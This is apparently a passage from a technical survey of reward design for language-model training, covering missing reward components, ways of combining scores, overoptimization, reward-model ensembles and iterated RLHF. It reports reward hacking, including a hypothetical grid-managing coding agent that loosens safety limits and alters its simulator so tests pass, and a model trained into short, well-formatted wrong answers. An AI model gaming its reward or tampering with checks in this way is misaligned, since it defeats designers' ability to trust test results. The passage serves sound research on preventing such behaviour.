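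The second test is useful because it shows how much of the first score came from basic skills. Designers who weight a new reward component by the value of what it measures, and leave the other weights unchanged, can make the same mistake as the school. Finding the better weights requires knowing how effort responds to the weights and what the unmeasured task is worth. Unlike the school in the example, designers of a reward model often know neither.

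### Omissions that matter only to a capable system

The harm from an omission also depends on how well the system can exploit it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse objectives that score outcomes without judging the actions that led to them. They compare a system that knows nothing about its environment with a highly capable system that maximizes an arbitrary reward. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to maximize a meaningless score. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between these two cases, so catastrophe in their model results from the system's competence.

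They then ask how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain to keep a fully capable system above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the greatest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with a probability of "yes" equal to the safety threshold V† and the other with a probability of V̄ + σ̄/2. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the system maximizes the best proxy that contains no information about the designers' wishes.

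Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive. They estimate that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent, including everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes. Since most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. But with less extreme values, such as V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The argument therefore depends on acceptable outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

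The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the rewards of similar ones. But components are useful largely because they generalize. For example, a single criterion against invented evidence applies to many answers. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that grouping may not help much, but their argument requires the outcomes in each group to be either all possible or all impossible.

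Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid to show why adding components may not be enough. The proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They accept that designers can usually repair a reward to rule out any failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A less capable agent would not find these exploits, so a component that penalizes tampering with the simulator might appear to have no effect in tests on that agent.

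Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the system's capability as well as updating its objective as it acts. They study a system that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus its divergence from a starting distribution over policies, so λ corresponds to 1/β in the penalized objective. They prove that, however few bits the designers can communicate, some proxy and some positive λ produce a better result than acting without information, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem shows that a useful level of optimization exists, but designers cannot use it to find that level for the proxy they have.

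## How the rule for combining components can undo the gain

The chatbot that replaced explanation with anecdotes had a reward that left out explanation. A reward can also fail when it includes everything important and each component measures something worthwhile. The problem is then the rule for combining the components, which determines which gains can offset which losses in a policy's total reward.

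### What each rule lets a policy give up

Suppose a judge scores three responses for accuracy and conciseness, each from 0 to 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Conciseness | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average ranks P first, the product ranks Q first and the minimum ranks R first. An average is a weighted sum, in which components trade off at a fixed rate. Because the weights are equal, a gain of 0.1 in accuracy always offsets a loss of 0.1 in conciseness, however little conciseness is left.

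When component scores are multiplied, the gain in one component needed to offset a loss in another depends on the scores. A 0.1 drop in conciseness reduces P's total by a third but R's by only a fifth, and a zero on either component makes the total zero. Multiplying also requires non-negative scores, because two negative scores would produce a positive total.

With a minimum, only the lowest component score counts. P could lose 0.7 of its accuracy without changing its total, so a policy can give up any surplus above the minimum without lowering its reward. The components also need comparable scales, or the one with the lowest numbers always sets the total. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) makes a related use of the minimum, as described by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. It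 scores a response with several reward models for the same goal and uses the worst score as the reward.

A constraint sets a floor for one component and maximizes another. If designers want the highest accuracy with conciseness of at least 0.4, Q is the best choice, but if they raise the floor to 0.5, R is. Higher accuracy can't make up for conciseness below the floor, and conciseness beyond the floor brings no further benefit.

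### What a fixed sum hides

Most teams combine components using a weighted sum with fixed weights. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine the differences between responses that this sum hides. They write a response's scores for accuracy, format and length as a list. With equal weights, [1, 0, 0], a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long, earns one point. So does [0, 1, 0], a wrong answer in the right format that is also too long. Changing the weights only produces different ties. If accuracy counts double, [1, 0, 0] ties with [0, 1, 1], a wrong answer with the right format and length.

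The training algorithm receives only the total of the component scores. If GRPO compares eight responses, and one scores [1, 0, 0] while the other seven score [0, 1, 0], every total is 1 and equals the group's average. The group then has no effect on the policy, although it contains a correct answer.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. Each response scored 0 or 1 for accuracy and 0 or 1 for format. The length score was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at the 3,000-token limit. When the three scores were added with equal weights, the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

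The best responses, [1, 1, 1], still earned the highest reward, with three points against two for the shortcut [0, 1, 1], a wrong answer with acceptable format and length. Training failed to produce the best responses reliably because format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and correct answers became rarer as the shortcut spread. If every response at a given step had the same chance of being correct, the share of groups of eight with no correct answer would rise from 9% at step 35 to 47% at step 40. Yuan and colleagues call this failure "aggregation-induced reward hacking" and stress that it can happen even when every component is valid.

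### Weights that follow the scores

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps the weighted sum but updates the weights during training. For each component i, it tracks a running average mᵢ, a standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the running average, Δᵢ. With the settings used for mathematics, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, three signals set the weight:

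- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5 · (m̄ − mᵢ)), where m̄ is the mean of the running averages. It is large when a component lags behind the others.
- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/mᵢ. It is large when a component's scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5 · Δᵢ). It is larger when a component is falling than when it is rising.

Softplus(z) is log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth function that is always positive. The new weight is

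wᵢ = k · SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (sum of SⱼVⱼPⱼ over all k components)

so the weights average one, and a component gets a very large weight only if several signals are high. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length average 0.9, all three scores are either 0 or 1, and none of the averages is changing. The weights are then 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. The shortcut [0, 1, 1] drops from 2 points to 0.27, while [1, 0, 0] rises from 1 point to 2.73.

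The table gives average scores, out of 100, on three sets of mathematics problems. The third and fourth rows show results for simpler adaptive rules from earlier work.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
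| More weight on fast improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

"Overall" is the paper's average of the other three columns, and fixed weights score higher on it than AMRP. This is expected, because training with fixed equal weights maximizes the same average. Whether the fixed weights failed therefore depends on how much the designers value accuracy. AMRP beats fixed weights only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.1 points of format or length, and it beats the rule that favours fast improvement only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 5.4. Many designers of a mathematics system would value accuracy that highly, but in that case equal weights never matched their priorities.

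Yuan and colleagues do not report a run that rewards accuracy alone, so their experiment compares ways of combining three components but cannot show whether adding format and length to an accuracy reward helped. AMRP raised accuracy by 4.8 points over the untrained model, but training on accuracy alone might have done better. The closest comparison is a fixed sum that gives accuracy twice the weight of each other component. It reached only 45.9, below the untrained model. When AMRP also permanently favored accuracy in the same ratio, it reached 60.2.

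The damage also depended on the optimizer and the starting model. With fixed equal weights, accuracy was 54.3 under PPO and 52.5 under GDPO, a variant of GRPO. AMRP raised these figures to 57.8 and 57.2. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5 to 15.9 with fixed weights and to 18.6 with AMRP.

In a second task, the components were the correctness of an answer and the quality of its citations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.7 for correctness before training, 37.4 with fixed weights and 65.7 with AMRP, which also raised the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. In one failure, the retrieved text contained the name that the question asked for, and the model cited the right document, but it described a government department and never gave the name. In a third task, helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, and AMRP's average was only 0.6 points higher for Qwen3-4B. The reward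 model used in training also produced these final scores, so they are weak evidence about the true objective.

The main results come from single runs and may vary a good deal by chance. With the settings above, a drop of 0.01 per step in a component's running average raises its progress signal by less than 4%, yet removing this signal lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 57.1. Small differences in weights could build up over training, but two runs with the same settings might also differ by this much. Still, accuracy was at least 54.5 in every setting Yuan and colleagues tried, well above the 37.5 for fixed weights.

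AMRP cannot determine why a component lags. If a checker wrongly rejects most good answers, AMRP gives it more weight because its average is low. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not validate the rewards themselves.

### Normalizing each component before adding

The sum is not the only place where information disappears. GRPO turns rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability:

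advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the division removes further distinctions. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no components. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better response meets both criteria instead of one.

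Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalizes each component within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that the advantages do not grow with the number of components. Before this rescaling, two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 still get advantages of ±0.71, but two with totals of 0 and 2 get ±1.41.

Dividing each component by its own standard deviation gives it a weight that changes from group to group. If one response in eight earns a yes-or-no component, that component counts about 1.5 times as much as it would if half of them earned it. This helps when correct answers are rare. But a component gets the same boost when seven responses in eight earn it, so a nearly perfect format score can also gain influence.

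GDPO doesn't always separate responses whose component scores add up to the same total. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages. Each component's normalized scores are non-zero, but the two components' scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. The same happens in the earlier group of eight, where one response scores [1, 0, 0] and seven score [0, 1, 0].

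GDPO usually improved on GRPO in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also preserves some distinctions, but the model trained that way never used the correct format.

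In mathematics, the two components were a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition.

| Model | Untrained | Trained with GRPO | Trained with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models did worse on the AIME than before training. GDPO did reduce the share of responses over the length limit, from 71–92% to 6.5% or less. On easier benchmarks, accuracy often rose, and GRPO was occasionally slightly ahead of GDPO. Like Yuan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues report no run with the accuracy reward alone, so the length reward's effect on accuracy is unknown.

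Other teams have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that answers questions with a search engine.

### Paying for one component only when another is earned

If the length reward outweighs the accuracy reward, designers might lower its weight. When Liu and colleagues reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 with DeepSeek-R1-7B, it hardly affected how often responses ran over the limit, and the rate on AIME clearly rose only at 0.25. With GRPO, the weight can cancel out completely. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the length weight.

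A more effective change was to pay the length reward only for correct answers. For yes-or-no components, this is a sum in which the second term is a product:

reward = correct + correct × short

A wrong answer now earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2, so being brief earns nothing unless the answer is correct. With this rule, the 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects under this rule.

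If the format and length rewards were given only for accurate answers, Yuan and colleagues' shortcut would earn zero points, but they did not test this. Under such a rule, the dependent rewards give no guidance on prompts where the policy never succeeds, and any mistake by the accuracy checker also causes them to be wrongly withheld or granted.

How rewards are combined can determine whether an added component appears to help. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code using GRPO and GDPO, two algorithms that combine rewards differently. They first rewarded passing tests and being short when all tests passed, and then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The third reward reduced errors on all four benchmarks under both algorithms. On CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. But the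 share of tests passed rose on three of the four benchmarks under GRPO, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and fell on all four under GDPO, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a team that judged the new component by tests passed would probably have kept it with GRPO and dropped it with GDPO.

### Stopping each component at its proxy point

All these rules reward a higher score on each component without limit, at least when the other conditions hold. An earlier approach instead gives each component a target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) base this approach on the observation that a component can be a good guide up to some value, which they call the proxy point, and a bad one beyond it.

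Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward component, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. When they trained on either component alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell.

The proxy points of two components are not independent. Suppose the true objective is highest when components a and b both average 4, and loses the square of each component's distance from 4. If training on a leaves b at zero, the true objective peaks at a = 4. If the components are correlated, so that each point of a raises b by half a point, the peak moves to a = 4.8, because raising a past 4 still brings b closer to 4. Designers who tested each component alone would set both targets at 4.8, which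 is too high. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both components and used its highest point to set the targets. These joint targets worked better in training than targets found separately.

To reach the targets, they used a Lagrangian method, which turns each constraint into a term with an adjustable weight. Let vᵢ be a component's average score, θᵢ its target and μᵢ its weight, called a multiplier. The policy maximizes

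−KL(π ‖ π₀) + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

while a second update adjusts the multipliers. If a component is below its target, its multiplier rises, so the component counts for more. If it is above, the multiplier falls. In one version, the multiplier stops at zero, so the policy must reach the target but may exceed it. In the other, the multiplier can become negative, which penalizes overshooting and holds the score close to the target. Once the targets are met, the policy's remaining goal is to stay close to the reference policy. AMRP also adjusts its weights during training, but it compares each component with the others, while this method compares it with a fixed target.

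Both versions scored higher in evaluation than PPO with a fixed weighted sum, even though Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten runs to find good weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. The version that penalizes overshooting did slightly better, probably because the other went past the target for intent. The penalizing version also stayed more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. A third version, which maximized the weighted sum but capped each component, was less stable and performed worse. The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the score level off too early, and setting them 10% too high pushed the components past the point where they were useful.

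Finding the targets requires some access to the true objective, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. This could mean pausing training now and then to ask human judges. To reduce the work, they used a search that tries new targets and measures the results within a single training run. The search worked well, but only a small range of targets was achievable, so the first guesses may already have been close.

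The evaluation score also favours the method, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose its measures so that both components would stop helping at some point. The score averages automatic measures of wording and diversity, and they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment shows that targets can help when proxy points exist, but it does not show how often real components have them or whether people would prefer the resulting replies.

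### Constraints since 2023

Later work has used constraints mainly to balance helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF, also from 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this procedure as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier change together.

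Another problem is that the theory covers only the average of all the policies and multipliers during training. Moskovitz and colleagues note that this average approaches the solution, but the final policy may not. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that averaging the parameters of a large model is not useful. It replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is over the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers for firm requirements, gives softer goals fixed weights, and aims to guarantee that the final policy converges.

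Dai and colleagues criticize Moskovitz and colleagues' method for staying too close to the starting policy. Distance from that policy is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable, so the method may also rule out good responses that the model could score correctly.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give some very harmful responses, because harmless ones offset them. If the limit is 0.1, a policy can give answers with a cost of 0 99% of the time and answers with a cost of 10 the other 1%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer methods that replace this limit. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average.

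## Why more components may not stop overoptimization

Even a good rule for combining scores works only if the scores track the true objective. Reward models are most accurate on responses like those they learned from, and training the policy moves it away from those responses. Designers can add a second reward model, hoping it will be right where the first is wrong. Whether this works depends on how fast the errors grow as optimization gets stronger, and on how many of them the models share.

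### How the gold reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

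They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the reward. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the penalty strength in policy training.) The values of a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

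The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). The gold reward there is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The divergence, d², is then 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach. With 60,000 responses, the gold reward falls to 1.16. If a better proxy halved b, the gold reward at 60,000 responses would be 2.16 and still rising.

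One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy chose "A sponge" from ten responses, with a gold score of 0.48. It chose a description of a tornado from 100 responses. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. When it chose from 30,000 responses, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

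Larger proxies overoptimized less. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every proxy size, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

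They attribute a lower a to random errors in the proxy, and b mainly to responses unlike the training data. Another reward model could help with both, provided its errors differ from those of the first.

### Combining several models of the same goal

The 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine reward models R₁, ..., Rₖ trained for the same purpose:

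- Averaging uses the mean score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, so it penalizes disagreement.

Suppose four models give a response 1 point and a fifth wrongly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. A second response gets 1.8 from all five models, so it scores 1.8 under every rule. Only averaging ranks the first response higher, because of the fifth model's mistake.

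*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the initial values of the output layer. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, and in one version the researchers flipped a quarter of them to simulate disagreement among annotators.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles reached a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, while the two cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably. With noisy labels, performance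 differed noticeably between ensembles of three and four models, but was usually about the same for four and five.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But the highest-scoring of 16 responses differed more than half the time between two models from different pretraining runs.

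When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, a larger reward model rated its choice above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

The table shows the results of training a policy to write these summaries. The scores come from the same larger reward model, and a smaller β allows stronger optimization.

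| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 220-million-parameter model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Average of five, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One 770-million-parameter model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

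With the smallest models, strong optimization lowered the score under all three rewards, though least with the varied ensemble. At the middle size, the score was still improving at β = 0.01 only with the varied ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter models, it was still improving under all three rewards. Ensembles and larger models therefore delay overoptimization. The larger reward model's scores may also understate the problem, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, detected more reward hacking.

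All these rules keep the reward on roughly the same scale as more models are added, but a plain sum does not. If a second model is nearly a copy of the first, the sum is about 2r₁, and the best policy for 2r₁ at penalty β is the best policy for r₁ at β/2. The second model therefore adds almost no information but makes optimization stronger. In the table, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 with one 770-million-parameter model reduces the score from 1.51 to 1.43. Summing three copies of that model at β = 0.03 would have the same effect. A team that adds a reward model without rescaling the sum may therefore push the policy past its peak.

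### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that worked on every member of an ensemble. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons contained lists, but roughly 50% did after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which left fewer statements that could be wrong.

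Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement doesn't help when all the reward models make the same error. If five models all give 5 points to a long list that is worth 1, the mean and the lowest score are both 5. The variance is zero, so the uncertainty-weighted score is 5 too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates a response by h points. Their scores then match those that accurate models would give to a response that really was h points better. To tell the two cases apart, designers need either outside evidence, such as a fact check, or assumptions about how the models err.

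A short calculation shows how shared errors limit the value of adding models. Suppose each of k models has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²]/k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as models are added, but the first stays at ρσ². The table gives the variance of the average as a share of σ².

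| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second model removes a quarter of the variance, and adding a fifth removes only about 3%. This fits the small difference between ensembles of four and five models in the 2023 experiments, but not the noticeable gap between three and four.

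The formula also gives an effective number of models, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is how many independent models would have the same average error. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. When Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. However, they had to measure these errors against another model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

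Selecting the highest-scoring of n responses also selects for large errors in the score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. This excludes any constant offset for the prompt. If the correlation between the models' errors is ρ = 0.5, four models choosing from about 1,600 responses have the same bound as one model choosing from 100. Adding more such models could not raise the 1,600 above 10,000.

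This bound concerns how far the score exceeds the true value, and does not by itself mean that the true value will fall. Independent normal errors only slow the improvement in true value, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The true value falls because of errors that grow on unfamiliar responses, where the components' errors may be more correlated than in tests on ordinary responses.

In a further experiment, Afrin and Shihab had up to five models choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules for combining them clearly beat a plain average. The average of all five picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The answers came from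 a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so stronger systems might give different results.

Training a new model on the residuals of the earlier ones makes it differ from them by design, while changing the random seed leaves the differences to chance. But any bias the annotators share remains in the combined reward.

### The limit of one set of comparisons

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 used models that are now old and small. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with newer ones. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, the paper reports the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192.

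This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. The exact form is less certain, since a line in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). The pattern also held for larger proxies, for noisy labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with reweighting by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

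They also derive a theoretical ceiling on the gain. In their model, every response has an independent true value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. If the policy's divergence is at most K, then

gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.9σ, and allowing more than about 7.6 nats of divergence does not raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 4%.

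The ceiling is the same however designers use the comparisons, whether they fit one reward model, ten, or a long series of corrections. In this model, a better set of components can bring the policy closer to the ceiling, but only more comparisons can raise it.

The ceiling, like Marklund and colleagues' bound, assumes that true values are independent. It therefore ignores generalization between similar responses and isn't a literal limit for a language model. The theory also assumes that designers choose pairs without knowing anything about the true values, so it doesn't cover comparisons chosen in response to what a trained policy does.

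### New comparisons from the current policy

In iterated RLHF, developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. The new comparisons cover the responses that the last round of training made common, including any that exploited the old reward.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

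R = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds gains bd · log k over a single round. The second round contributes 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. The term with a doesn't change, so on these assumptions repeated rounds don't reduce the effect of random errors. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the rounds became too short.

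Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They varied which comparisons each new reward model was trained on, whether earlier reward models stayed in use, and which policy each round started from.

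Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold reward. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, was less effective but still far better than stopping after one round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under all three approaches. There were no more comparisons in the latest round than in the first, so the advantage of using the latest ones must come from covering the current policy's responses. Pooling also provides more data.

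With 70-million-parameter models, keeping every round's reward model and averaging their scores or parameters did not clearly improve on using the latest one alone. Retraining one reward model on all the data worked better than accumulating four. With 160-million-parameter models, though, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, so the weak results with the smaller models may partly reflect their size.

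The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last trained policy, early overoptimization was hard to undo, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This counts against Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumption that each round adds its gain to the one before. Starting from a blend of the earlier policies worked better, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

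Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every design. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved closer together and then apart as the policy moved further from its starting point. New comparisons made the reward reliable over a wider range of responses, but strong enough optimization still took the policy beyond that range.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current systems. Aouad and colleagues used a large gold reward but only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and Wolf and colleagues trained policies that are tiny by today's standards. New comparisons may also be less useful in practice than in these experiments, because the gold reward's labels are correct by definition, while human annotators may repeat the same biases in every round.

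## Experiments that add one reward component at a time

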